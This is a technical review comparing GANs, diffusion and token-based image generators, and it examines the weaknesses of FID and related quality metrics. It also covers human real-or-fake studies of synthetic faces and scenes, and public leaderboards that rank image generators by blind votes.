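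The raters preferred the GAN, which had a win rate of 91% on 244 test pictures, counting a draw as half a win. The automatic scores were closer. The diffusion model had slightly lower pixel error, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 26.7 decibels compared with 26.0, while the GAN was better on structural similarity and perceptual distance. The GAN took 0.24 seconds to enlarge a 256-pixel picture to 1,024 pixels, and the diffusion model took 3.2 seconds.

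Super-resolution may suit GANs unusually well, because the small input picture already fixes the subject, the layout and most of the colours. The generator only has to add fine texture, and one convincing output per input is enough. Mode collapse, a GAN's tendency to produce a narrow range of outputs, therefore matters much less here than when the generator has to produce a thousand classes of picture from random numbers. The pixel loss also gives the generator a correct answer for every input, which an ordinary GAN never has. Kuznedelev and colleagues say that mode collapse could become a problem in tasks that need several different outputs for the same input, but they did not test such tasks.

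Their second experiment fits this explanation. They added blur, noise and compression damage to the small pictures, so that the models had to fill in more detail, and retrained both models on them. The diffusion model now needed 940,000 updates, and the GAN's win rate against it fell to 66%. The GAN won only about 30% of comparisons against SUPIR and DiffBIR, which build on large pretrained text-to-image diffusion models, although it had beaten both on the undamaged pictures. Knowledge of what things look like seems to matter more as the input gets worse, but these two systems are also much larger, so their win is weak evidence about the training objective.

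The GAN's success depended on the adversarial loss. Raters preferred the finished GAN to the version trained only on pixel error in about 95% of comparisons. The two training objectives also led to different faults. The GAN tended to oversharpen and invent unnatural textures, while the diffusion model's pictures were often pale and lacked the finest detail.

### Diffusion and token prediction at equal compute

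Kilian and colleagues made the closest comparison between diffusion and token Transformers. They trained diffusion, next-token and masked-token models in four sizes, from about 130 million to 3.1 billion parameters, on the same large set of captioned web images at 256 pixels. They calculated each model's training compute by multiplying the number of operations in one forward pass by three, to account for the backward pass, and then by the number of training samples.

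They measured realism with a version of FID that uses the features of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The resulting values are much larger than ordinary FIDs and cannot be compared with them. They measured fit to the prompt with the CLIP score, which is higher when CLIP's features for a picture and its prompt are more similar.

At small training budgets, next-token prediction gave the best FID. Diffusion improved faster as computation grew, and the trends suggested that it would eventually catch up. Both token methods had clearly better CLIP scores than diffusion. In all three families, smaller models trained for longer often beat larger ones, so size alone predicted quality poorly.

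The autoencoders were hard to match because diffusion needs continuous codes and token prediction needs discrete ones. Kilian and colleagues tried stopping a continuous autoencoder's training once it reconstructed images about as well as the discrete tokenizer. Diffusion models trained on its codes did much worse than models trained on the codes of a fully trained autoencoder with similar accuracy, so the structure of the codes evidently matters as well as the detail they keep. They used the fully trained autoencoder for the main experiments, where it reconstructed images slightly better than the tokenizer.

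The token models' advantage in following prompts may come from their more compressed codes rather than from token prediction itself. Among the diffusion models, the one with the smallest codes had the best CLIP score late in training.

The training schedules differed too. The token models used their usual decaying learning rate, while the diffusion models used a constant one, which made runs easy to extend. A side experiment with mid-sized models shows that the constant rate put diffusion at a disadvantage. The diffusion model had an FID of 71.8 with a constant rate and averaged weights, and a decaying rate lowered it to 69.3.

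The next-token model in the same experiment took about the same compute to train and had an FID of 75.7 with a decaying learning rate. Diffusion was therefore already ahead on realism at that size, even with its less favourable schedule, though the next-token model kept a small lead on the CLIP score, 0.226 compared with 0.220. Diffusion may therefore have caught up within the range of sizes tested.

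The study found no single best approach. It recommends diffusion where picture quality and a short wait matter most, and next-token prediction where fit to the prompt or the cost of serving many users matters more. It covers only the first stage of training, and commercial systems usually go through further tuning and distillation, either of which could change the ranking. Kilian and colleagues also took most of their settings from earlier work, so each family's results depended on how well other researchers had already tuned it.

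### One step against many

Fair comparison is in question again for one-step generators trained without a discriminator, because developers report results at different guidance strengths and numbers of steps. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) tested three one-step and five multi-step models under common settings. It used 1 and 25 steps, with both a fixed guidance scale of 7 and each developer's preferred scale. The table gives results at the preferred scales. PickScore is a network's prediction of which pictures people would like, and higher is better.

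| Model | Steps | FID | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved MeanFlow | 1 | 3.85 | 20.13 |
| Improved MeanFlow | 25 | 5.62 | 20.41 |
| SiT | chosen by the solver | 3.83 | 20.17 |
| Diffusion Transformer with RAE | 25 | 2.61 | 20.43 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1 | 186.03 | 18.60 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 25 | 20.14 | 22.04 |
| FLUX.1 | 25 | 25.67 | 22.13 |

The fairest comparison is between Improved MeanFlow and SiT, both XL/2-size Transformers trained on ImageNet labels. Their scores are nearly identical, even though Improved MeanFlow makes a picture in one step and SiT needs dozens of network passes. The diffusion Transformer with RAE, a newer autoencoder, does better than both on ImageNet. Its lead disappears on a new collection of web photographs of the same classes, where the FIDs are 10.64 for Improved MeanFlow, 10.18 for SiT and 10.79 for the model with RAE.

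Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, two large text-to-image models, have the highest predicted preference. Their pictures also look more coherent than those of MeanFlow and its improved version, which show distorted faces and muddled fine structure. The test cannot establish that one-step generation causes these distortions, because it did not match training data, model size or training computation, and the two text-to-image models trained on far more varied pictures with captions. The text-to-image models' poor FIDs are equally uninformative, because these models were not trained to reproduce ImageNet.

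The matched guidance scale of 7 favored Improved MeanFlow over SiT. It is close to the 6 that suits Improved MeanFlow but far above the 1.5 that SiT's developers recommend. At 7, Improved MeanFlow's one-step FID rose only to 4.07, while SiT's rose from 3.83 to 22.44. Because the same scale can affect models very differently, a fairer test would tune the guidance for each model by a common rule.

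## Tests of the quality scores themselves

Researchers have checked the scores against human judgement, recomputed them with other feature networks, and applied them to real photographs, where the right answer is known. These tests support the finding that diffusion models overtook the GANs of 2019. They also show that FID overstated the quality of StyleGAN-XL, the GAN that seemed to match diffusion models in 2022, and that small differences in FID no longer rank the best models reliably.

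### What FID measures

The features that FID compares are the 2,048 numbers that Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, computes just before choosing a class. For each set of pictures, a program works out the mean of these features, $\mu$, and their covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With $r$ for real and $g$ for generated,

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big),$$

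where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, this reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in spreads (standard deviations).

Suppose the real data have mean 0 and spread 1. A model with mean 0.5 and the right spread scores 0.5² = 0.25, and so does a model with the right mean and a spread of only 0.5. They get the same score for different faults. The first model's output is as varied as the data but in the wrong place, which is a fault of realism. The second has a fault of variety, because it stays where real values are common and rarely produces the extremes.

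FID also ignores everything except means and covariances. If the real data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1, a model that produces only the values −1 and 1, equally often, has a perfect score of 0. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) adjusted the pixels of 512 images of pure noise until the mean and covariance of their features matched those of ImageNet photographs. The results still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 real photographs. (Both figures are high because the samples are so small.) A low FID therefore doesn't guarantee that images look realistic, though an ordinary generator is unlikely to produce images like Chen's by accident.

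A more realistic failure is a generator that has stored a few photographs. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) repeated 10,000 real ImageNet photographs, less than 1% of the training set, five times each to make the usual 50,000 images. This set had an FID of 3.47, better than the 3.94 that Dhariwal and Nichol's best diffusion system achieved in 2021.

FID depends more on realism for some datasets and more on variety for others. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 15 to 50 denoising steps and compared the output with six collections of pictures. On FFHQ faces, precision (realism) accounted for 99% of the variation in FID and recall (variety) for 67%. On ImageNet, recall accounted for 95% and precision for 69%. Extra steps generally improved the pictures, according to a network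 that predicts human preferences, but FID improved only on the face collections and got worse on ImageNet. The evidence comes from one diffusion model at eight settings, so it may not apply to comparisons between model families. It is consistent with results from 2021, when diffusion models beat BigGAN-deep on FID and recall but not on precision.

### Human judgement beside the scores

In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023), Stein, Cresswell and colleagues tested 41 generators trained on four datasets, using 100,000 pictures from each generator. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 answers. Each time, they saw one picture, either generated or from the training set, and decided whether it was real. The human error rate is the share of wrong answers, so a higher rate means more convincing pictures.

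| Training set | Generators | Families, from most to least convincing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | diffusion; GANs; variational autoencoders; normalizing flows |
| ImageNet | 11 | diffusion; then token Transformers and GANs, with no significant difference |
| LSUN bedrooms | 8 | diffusion; then Transformers, GANs and a consistency model (a fast relative of diffusion), with no significant difference |
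| FFHQ faces | 9 | GANs, diffusion and Transformers, with no significant difference; variational autoencoder |

FID often ranked the models differently. On bedrooms, for example, a GAN had the best FID, 1.79, while the best diffusion model had 2.20. The tie on faces is weak evidence, because only one diffusion model was tested and its FID was 8.11, much worse than the 4.98 its developers had reported.

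Variety does not seem to explain the mismatch. FID rewards variety as well as realism, while the participants judged only realism, so Stein and colleagues measured variety within each ImageNet class separately. GigaGAN matched the variety of real photographs less closely than most diffusion models did, yet only one diffusion model had a better FID. They also found that participants did not mistake unusual real photographs for fakes, a bias that would have penalised varied generators.

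The sampling settings favoured diffusion models on ImageNet, because most of them used guidance while the GANs did not use truncation, their equivalent of guidance. This difference cannot explain the result on bedroom images, where diffusion models also did better and Dhariwal and Nichol's model used no guidance.

Stein and colleagues blamed much of the mismatch on Inception-v3. They recomputed the scores with eight other feature networks and recommended DINOv2, which was trained on a broad collection of images without labels. The Fréchet distance agreed much better with human judgement when they computed it from DINOv2's features. Precision did not consistently follow the human error rate, even with better features.

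Measuring distance on DINOv2 features does not remove the conflict between realism and variety. When DiT's guidance strength was raised from 1.5 to 4, people mistook its pictures for real ones more often, but the pictures varied less within each class. Its FID rose from 2.80 to 17.24, and its distance on DINOv2 features also got worse, though it remained very good compared with other models'. Lee and Pak found that their dataset effect also persisted with DINOv2.

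### Classifier features inside the discriminator

Inception-v3 learned features that distinguish the ImageNet classes, none of which is for faces. Stein and colleagues mapped which parts of an image influenced FID and found that, in face photographs, these parts usually lay outside the face. In bedroom images, the influence was concentrated on a single object.

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues showed in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) that FID's reliance on an ImageNet classifier makes it easy to distort. When they selected generated pictures so that the classifier predicted each class about as often as it did for real pictures, FID fell substantially although the pictures were no better. They also described an accidental case, in which a small GAN with ImageNet-pretrained features in its discriminator matched StyleGAN2's FID but did worse with human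 judges.

Some GANs, such as StyleGAN-XL, use a discriminator that works on features an ImageNet classifier extracts from the images. This trains the generator to match the statistics of those features, which overlap heavily with the ones FID compares. Faults that the features don't capture are therefore corrected little in training and barely worsen the FID score.

Vashist and colleagues compare StyleGAN-XL with a mid-sized version of Improved MeanFlow. Both have an FID of 2.09, are similar in size (166 and 174 million parameters) and generate each picture in a single pass. With DINOv2 features, the Fréchet distance is 318 for StyleGAN-XL and 208 for Improved MeanFlow. Leakage from the classifier would produce such a gap, but so could other differences between the models. DiT and SiT, two diffusion Transformers with no classifier-based discriminator, also rank differently on the two measures.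 SiT has the better FID (1.74 against 1.92), but DiT has the better DINOv2 distance (109 against 151).

### Training a generator on FID

Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, further trained existing generators with FID itself as the loss. A batch of 1,024 pictures is too small to estimate the covariances, and using the batch alone made one model's FID worse. They therefore kept a running average of the feature statistics over many batches and adjusted the generator only through the newest batch. This stage of training used only the stored mean and covariance of the features of real photographs, not the photographs themselves.

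The method lowered the FID of pMF-H, a one-step generator that works directly on pixels, from 2.29 to 0.72. ImageNet's validation photographs, which were kept out of training, have an FID of 1.68. By this measure, the generator's pictures are more like the training set than these real photographs are.

Part of this paradox arises because the validation set evidently differs a little from the training set. In Vashist and colleagues' tests, 50,000 photographs drawn from the training set scored 0.85, so a generator could get well below 1.68 simply by learning its training data well. But an FID of 0.72 is lower even than 0.85, so differences at this level are no longer a good measure of how real the pictures look.

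To expose faults that Inception-v3 misses, Yang and colleagues compute the Fréchet distance (FD) with six feature networks and divide each result by the distance for validation photographs:

$$\mathrm{FDr}^6=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\frac{\mathrm{FD}_i(\text{generated},\text{training})}{\mathrm{FD}_i(\text{validation},\text{training})}.$$

Validation photographs score exactly 1. The table gives the ratios for pMF-H before the extra training, after training on FID, and after training on three of the networks together (Inception-v3, MAE and SigLIP2).

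| Feature network | Before | Trained on FID | Trained on three networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1.37 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | 1.15 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| DINOv2 | 5.43 | 3.58 | 1.74 |
| MAE | 6.25 | 3.42 | 0.35 |
| SigLIP2 | 15.33 | 10.81 | 2.46 |
| CLIP | 11.68 | 10.27 | 5.77 |
| Average | 6.87 | 4.86 | 1.89 |

Training on FID improved this model's results on every network, but by the measure of four of the six, its pictures are still more than three times as far from the training set as real photographs are. In a harsher test, Yang and colleagues deliberately over-optimised a smaller model for the Inception-based scores. Its FID was 2.09, better than DiT's published 2.27, but its pictures had unnatural colours and obvious defects, and its six-network ratio was 50.66.

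Seventeen people also cast 2,929 votes on grids of nine pictures. They preferred the models trained on three networks to the originals. The best of these models, with an FID of 0.77, still lost to real photographs. The vote did not include the version that scored 0.72, but its six-network ratio was worse, so there is little reason to expect that it would have done better.

The ratio still compares only means and covariances, and it depends on which networks are averaged. SigLIP2 and CLIP supply 72% of the total for the FID-trained model above, because validation photographs are very close to the training set in those two networks' features. Developers can also train models on the networks the ratio uses, as the last column shows. Yang and colleagues present the ratio as more robust than FID but not as a replacement for human evaluation.

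### Recall and nearest-picture distances

Recall was meant to measure variety alone. Each generated picture is given a ball in feature space that reaches to its $k$-th nearest generated neighbour, and recall is the share of real pictures that fall inside at least one ball. Precision is computed the same way, with the real and generated pictures swapped. In sparse regions the balls are large, so they can include pictures that are not very similar to the one at the centre. When Vashist and colleagues added increasing distortion to 5,000 photographs, both measures stayed at 1.00.

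They propose measuring the distances directly. Their Chamfer distance, borrowed from the comparison of 3D shapes, is the average distance from each picture in set $A$ to the nearest picture in set $B$:

$$d(A,B)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\min_{b\in B}\lVert f(a)-f(b)\rVert,$$

where $f$ gives a picture's features. From generated to real pictures, this is the fidelity distance, which is large when generated pictures resemble nothing real. From real to generated pictures, it is the coverage distance, which is large when the generator has left out parts of the data. Lower is better for both.

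Vashist and colleagues scored growing sets of real photographs as if a generator had made them. Recall stayed flat, at 0.52 for 10,000 photographs, 0.49 for 30,000 and 0.50 for 50,000, while the coverage distance fell from 10.57 to 9.56. They count the flat recall as a failure, because a larger set covers the data more densely. Flat recall is arguably reasonable, since all three sets come from the same distribution and a measure of the distribution should not depend on sample size. A score of about 0.5 for a perfect generator is harder to defend. Recall also depends on $k$. Raising $k$ from 1 to 10 raised one model's recall from 0.44 to 0.91.

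Other tests kept the set at 50,000 photographs but changed which ones it contained. All the nearest-neighbour measures in these tests used $k=3$.

| Real photographs scored | FID | Recall | Coverage distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 classes equally | 0.76 | 0.71 | 10.09 |
| All classes, but 100 of them supply 90% | 26.64 | 0.74 | 11.14 |
| Only 500 classes | 7.80 | 0.56 | 11.23 |
| Only 100 classes | 35.46 | 0.36 | 12.99 |
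| 10,000 photographs, five times each | 3.47 | 0.00 | 10.53 |

Recall falls when whole classes are missing, so it can detect outright mode dropping, but it does not detect a severe imbalance between classes. It also drops to zero for repeated pictures, because the ball around each copy extends only as far as its nearest neighbours, which are identical to it, and so has zero radius.

Published precision and recall figures can also be compared with those of real photographs. Yang and colleagues computed a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.66 for validation photographs. BigGAN-deep's precision is higher, at 0.87. A precision this high suggests that a model keeps to typical pictures, and is poor evidence that its pictures look more real than those of a model with a precision of 0.82.

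### StyleGAN-XL against DiT

Vashist and colleagues then scored trained generators on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. They compared 100,000 generated pictures with 100,000 training photographs, using DINOv2 features scaled to unit length, and multiplied the distances by 100. For several of the same models, their FIDs are about 0.3 lower than Yang and colleagues', a difference larger than the gap between many leading models. This is probably because Vashist and colleagues generated twice as many pictures.

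| Model | Kind | FID | Fidelity distance | Coverage distance | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | GAN | 6.67 | 81.8 | 70.7 | 0.06 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.09 | 76.2 | 62.6 | 0.18 |
| DiT-XL/2, 250 steps | diffusion | 1.92 | 58.0 | 53.9 | 0.35 |
| SiT-XL/2 | flow | 1.74 | 63.1 | 54.8 | 0.36 |
| VAR, 2 billion parameters | token | 1.63 | 58.3 | 52.8 | 0.38 |
| RAR-XL | token | 1.19 | 67.6 | 56.9 | 0.25 |
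| IMM, one step | one-step | 8.11 | 80.5 | 60.0 | 0.38 |
| Improved MeanFlow, 174 million parameters | one-step flow | 2.09 | 65.8 | 56.7 | 0.24 |
| Drifting-L | one-step | 1.24 | 69.0 | 57.1 | 0.31 |

StyleGAN-XL and DiT have nearly the same FID, but DiT is much better on both distances. For unit-length features, a distance of 58.0 corresponds to an angle of about 34 degrees between two pictures' features, and 76.2 to about 45 degrees. DiT is still better on both distances with 50 steps, although its FID of 3.36 is then clearly worse than StyleGAN-XL's. The smaller Improved MeanFlow model also beats StyleGAN-XL on both distances, so model size and the number of passes cannot fully explain the difference.

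The fidelity and coverage distances overlap. Vashist and colleagues distorted the 5,000 photographs without removing any subject, yet the coverage distance rose as much as the fidelity distance, from about 31.4 to 35.0. StyleGAN-XL's poor coverage could therefore partly reflect poor realism. But the generator IMM, running in one step, has worse fidelity than StyleGAN-XL and better coverage, which suggests that poor realism is not the only cause.

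An average can also hide the loss of rare subjects. In the tests on real photographs, removing half the classes raised the coverage distance by only 11%. A generator that copied the reference photographs would get a perfect fidelity distance of zero. Guidance also affects the results, and each model ran at its developers' default setting. Vashist and colleagues did not test whether people agree with the new distances, so the evidence from human judgments favoring DiT's family over GANs comes from Stein and colleagues.

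### Which rankings survive

Diffusion models beat BigGAN on every measure. The human error rates also provide some of the evidence, missing in 2021, that diffusion models make better individual pictures than GANs, at least when each family is taken as a group. StyleGAN-XL also beats BigGAN on both Chamfer distances, on recall, and in the earlier tests with other feature networks and human judges.

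StyleGAN-XL and DiT no longer appear tied when they are rescored with DINOv2. StyleGAN-XL's recall on DINOv2 features is about half of DiT's, so the finding that the gap in variety had almost closed does not hold for this GAN. The newer GANs may do better, but none of these tests includes R3GAN, GAT or the adversarial flow models. Rescoring GAT with DINOv2 would have the same problem as scoring StyleGAN-XL with Inception-v3, because GAT's training relied on DINOv2's features.

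Diffusion models and token Transformers still score similarly, and neither family is better on every measure. VAR, a token Transformer, is about level with the diffusion model DiT on fidelity and slightly ahead on coverage, and its six-network ratio of 6.70 is better than the 8.44 of SiT, another diffusion model. RAR-XL, also a token Transformer, has a much lower FID than DiT but does worse on both distances.

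The record FIDs of one-step generators are less reliable. Drifting-L has a better FID than DiT but clearly worse fidelity and coverage, and its six-network ratio of 10.92 is worse than SiT's. But a single pass can produce pictures as good as those made in many steps. After Yang and colleagues trained pMF-H on three feature networks, none of them DINOv2, its fidelity distance was 52.0 and its coverage distance 51.8, both better than DiT's after 250 steps.

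## Human judgement: real-or-fake tests and blind votes

GANs were the first generators to make pictures that people could not tell from photographs, though only of close-up faces. By 2022, people sorting StyleGAN2 faces from real ones did no better than chance. Diffusion and token models later made convincing scenes of many kinds, but people can still tell that most of their pictures are generated unless someone has picked out the best. The public now compares more than a hundred image generators in blind votes, and none of those with a published design is a stand-alone GAN.

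Stein and colleagues measured human error rates for research models trained on the same image datasets. Most of the experiments below test finished products, so their results also depend on the training data, the prompts and how the pictures were selected.

### GAN faces

An early benchmark, *HYPE* (2019), measured how long people had to see a face to tell whether it was real or fake. In tests using CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, evaluators recognised the output of two weaker GANs, BEGAN and WGAN-GP, at about 100 milliseconds, the shortest exposure tested. They needed 364 milliseconds for ProGAN and 439 for StyleGAN with truncation. In another comparison, truncation made StyleGAN's faces more convincing, increasing the time evaluators needed from 241 to 363 milliseconds.

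The best-known result, from *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (Nightingale and Farid, 2022), is for StyleGAN2. According to Farid's account in *How realistic are AI-generated faces?*, 315 paid participants each saw 128 faces, half of them real, and classified 48.2% correctly. They had unlimited time and were about equally likely to misjudge real and synthetic faces. Training helped a little, as another 219 people who first learned about typical faults and then received feedback after every answer classified 59.0% correctly.

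The choice of photographs made the test harder. In *Synthetic faces*, Nightingale, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to find the FFHQ photographs most similar to each of 400 StyleGAN2 faces, then picked a match for each face by hand. They avoided photographs with complex backgrounds or other people, because StyleGAN2 rarely produces these and participants could have used them as a clue. The result therefore shows that StyleGAN2 faces look like simple portrait photographs, but not that they match the full range of portraits people take.

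In some later experiments, people judged StyleGAN2 faces to be human more often than real faces, an effect psychologists call hyperrealism. Kim and Kim note in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) that the effect is strongest for White faces.

### Newer generators against the same kind of photograph

Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 also took their real faces from FFHQ, which makes them easier to compare with the StyleGAN2 study. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, gave ChatGPT 96 of the photographs from that study and, for each one, asked for a fictional person of the same gender and ethnicity, with the same background and lighting. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, used 20 faces from Adobe Firefly,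 a diffusion model. Kim and Kim used 70 portraits from ChatGPT-4o and 70 from Google's Imagen 3. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reanalyses their data and gives the accuracy for each generator.

| Experiment | Generator | People | All faces classified correctly | Synthetic faces recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and Farid | StyleGAN2 | 315 | 48% | about 48% |
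| Kramer and colleagues | ChatGPT | 110 | 43% | about 28% |
| Ivory and colleagues | Adobe Firefly | 172 | 65% | 57% |
| Kim and Kim | ChatGPT-4o | 1,664 | 85%, both generators together | 80% |
| Kim and Kim | Imagen 3 | the same people | as above | 89% |

The Firefly faces were easier to recognise as fake than StyleGAN2's, although participants saw each one for only 2.75 seconds. Participants judged 74% of the photographs and 43% of the Firefly faces to be real, the opposite of hyperrealism. Ivory and colleagues suggest that diffusion models may make more distinctive faces, while GAN faces lie closer to the average face. They also point out that their study included four ethnic groups, while the hyperrealism study they compare it with used only White faces.

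The two ChatGPT results differ widely. In Kramer and colleagues' experiment, participants recognised 58% of the photographs, which implies that they recognised about 28% of the synthetic faces. A statistical model of the same answers gives an estimate of 20% for a typical participant and synthetic face. Kim and Kim's participants recognised 80% of the synthetic faces.

One likely reason is that Kramer and colleagues edited every synthetic picture by hand, adjusting only its colour temperature, saturation, brightness, contrast and blur to match the photograph. These settings affect the cues that helped Kim and Kim's participants most. Phone users who relied on texture scored 4 percentage points higher, other things being equal, and those who looked for a painting-like appearance scored 2.4 points higher. People may often recognise a generated face by the picture's overall look, which simple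 editing can change, rather than by faults in the face.

The generators may also have differed. Kramer and colleagues describe ChatGPT's generator as DALL-E, a diffusion model, while Kim and Kim used GPT-4o's native generator, which is autoregressive, like a Transformer that predicts the next token.

Accuracy also depends on the viewer. Among Kim and Kim's phone users, it fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age, or 18 points over 30 years. Among computer users, it fell by about 7 points over the same span. Differences this large make it risky to rank generators from separate experiments. The table does show that faces from newer generators were not always harder to recognise as fake than StyleGAN2's, which agrees with the tie Stein and colleagues found between the families on faces.

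### Why close-up faces came first

Faces suited GANs because the training pictures were so alike. Farid explains that StyleGAN aligns faces during both training and generation, so the eyes are always level, in the same place and the same distance apart. The pictures show one person from the neck up, facing roughly forwards, usually against a plain background. The generator can therefore learn a single layout, without having to model different numbers of people, where they stand or how their hands meet the things they hold.

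The remaining faults were mostly where people rarely look. Farid describes mismatched earrings, uneven glasses frames and impossible shapes in the background, while viewers look mainly at the eyes and mouth. The test also could not reveal the GANs' main weakness, which is that they produce too narrow a range of faces, because each answer concerned only one face.

Neither advantage applies to open-ended scenes. The subject can be anywhere and any size, so a generator has to learn thousands of layouts, including rare ones. GANs trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet lost much of that variety. Users also need a way to request a particular scene. Kramer and colleagues note that GANs like StyleGAN2 produce faces in the style of their training set, and that users generally cannot choose the person's gender or the background.

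Diffusion and token models brought text prompts and training on captioned pictures of almost every subject. GANs can also generate images from prompts, as GigaGAN does, but GigaGAN appeared in 2023, when text-to-image diffusion models were already in wide use.

### Open-ended scenes

By 2023, people often misjudged whether images of mixed subjects were real or generated. In *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), participants correctly identified 66.9% of photographs from the internet as real but only 55.8% of generated pictures as fake, or about 61% overall.

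Microsoft's "Real or Not" quiz gave a similar result on a much larger scale. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) analysed about 287,000 answers from 12,500 people who played during one week of August 2024. The quiz used 350 photographs, about 700 diffusion pictures from systems such as DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6 and Stable Diffusion XL, and some GAN faces. Players were right 62% of the time. About two-thirds of the pictures they saw were synthetic, so someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67%. Players did best on pictures of people and worst on natural and urban landscapes.

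The quiz is one of the few tests to include both GAN and diffusion pictures, and the GAN faces were among the most deceptive. Players recognised fewer than half of them as fake. They did equally badly on inpaintings, photographs in which a diffusion model has replaced one object or area. Roca and colleagues think the GAN faces fooled players because they look like amateur photographs, as their training pictures did, while most diffusion images have a polished, studio-like style that the public has learned to recognise. They attribute this difference to the training data, not the architecture.

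Roca and colleagues warn against using the quiz to rank generators. They included easy and hard pictures from each system, but not in equal proportions. The GAN pictures were all faces, while the diffusion pictures covered many subjects. The quiz shows that old GAN faces could still fool people in 2024, but it doesn't show that GANs are more realistic in general.

The most detailed study of diffusion pictures is *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025). The researchers made more than 3,000 pictures of people with Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion, and kept the 450 that looked most real. In the main part of the experiment, 37,568 people tried to tell these from 149 photographs. They correctly identified 76% of the synthetic pictures and 74% of the photographs. The analysis left out pictures that more than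 90% of viewers had classified correctly, so these figures make the generators look slightly better than they were.

| Type of picture | Synthetic pictures recognised | Photographs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 72.7% | 71.1% |
| One person, full figure | 77.2% | 75.5% |
| Posed group | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| Candid group | 73.4% | 74.8% |

Kamali and colleagues conclude that more complex scenes are easier to recognise as synthetic because more can go wrong in them. Their averages only partly support this, since candid groups, the most complex type, were nearly as hard to identify as portraits. But the 90% rule may have removed many of the worst group pictures. The researchers also had such trouble making convincing groups with Stable Diffusion that three-quarters of its pictures in the experiment were portraits.

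Portraits were the easiest subject in Microsoft's quiz and the hardest in Kamali and colleagues' study, but the results are compatible. Every picture in the study contained people, while the quiz compared people with landscapes and objects. A landscape has no face or hands to check, and few viewers would notice an odd branch on a tree.

People recognised more of the synthetic pictures when they had longer to look, 72% with one second and 82% with 20 seconds. The share of synthetic pictures that fooled more than half of their viewers fell from 43% with one second to 17% with unlimited time. Longer viewing helped most with objects that could not work as shown, such as a guitar with slack strings or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket.

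Kamali and colleagues also measured how much their selection of pictures affected viewers' accuracy. They reused the prompts from 39 of the selected pictures to generate 482 more, without discarding any. The selected pictures were harder to recognise as generated than 84% of the new ones. Selection lowered accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points for Midjourney, 17 for Stable Diffusion and 19 for Firefly. In 2024, diffusion models could therefore make pictures that most people took for photographs, but not reliably.

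Accuracy can fall close to chance when researchers deliberately choose difficult pictures. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, paired photographs from a web collection with carefully selected Midjourney pictures, and the 165 users were right 54% of the time. This result and the 85% in Kim and Kim's experiment date from 2025 and 2026, too close together to show a trend over time. They mainly show how much accuracy depends on the choice of pictures.

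*Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images* describes a small experiment in which 32 doctors judged real, GAN and diffusion pictures of the inside of the colon. Of their ratings, 61% were correct. All 32 recognised one GAN picture as synthetic, in which the polyp's shape was too perfect, while 26 misjudged one diffusion picture. These two pictures were the extremes of the set, so they don't measure the overall difference between the two methods. The study also reports that GAN pictures almost always lacked the fine blood vessels and texture of a real polyp, while diffusion pictures lacked them only sometimes.

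### Blind votes on systems in use

Real-or-fake tests take months to run and publish, and cover few systems. Public leaderboards cover many more and are always up to date, but voters answer a different question. On Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, visitors compare pictures by two systems without knowing which system made which. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings. If system A has rating $R_A$ and system B has $R_B$, the expected share of votes for A is

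$$P(A\text{ wins})=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst led with a rating of 1195, followed by its GPT Image 2.5 Flare with 1189. Each rating had a margin of error of 9 points, so the order of the two is uncertain. The highest-rated system with open weights, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, had 1035. By the formula, Sunburst would win about 72% of votes against Qwen-Image-2.1 and about 98% against DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 system, which had a rating of 542.

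Ratings from different dates are not comparable. Artificial Analysis's table gave GPT Image 2 a rating of 1339 around mid-2026 and 1171 in September. Part of the drop may come from a change in the scale, which now fixes FLUX.2 [dev] at 1000. But the gaps between systems also changed. HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 was level with GPT Image 1.5 in the earlier table and 85 points behind it in September. The ratings of recently added systems are best treated as provisional.

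A second site, Arena (2026), publishes separate tables for different kinds of prompt. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst is also first in its table for art prompts, dated 29 November 2026, with a score of 1,422. A later model, GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst, is second with 1,418 at its medium setting. The highest-scoring model from another company is Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.7, with 1,376.

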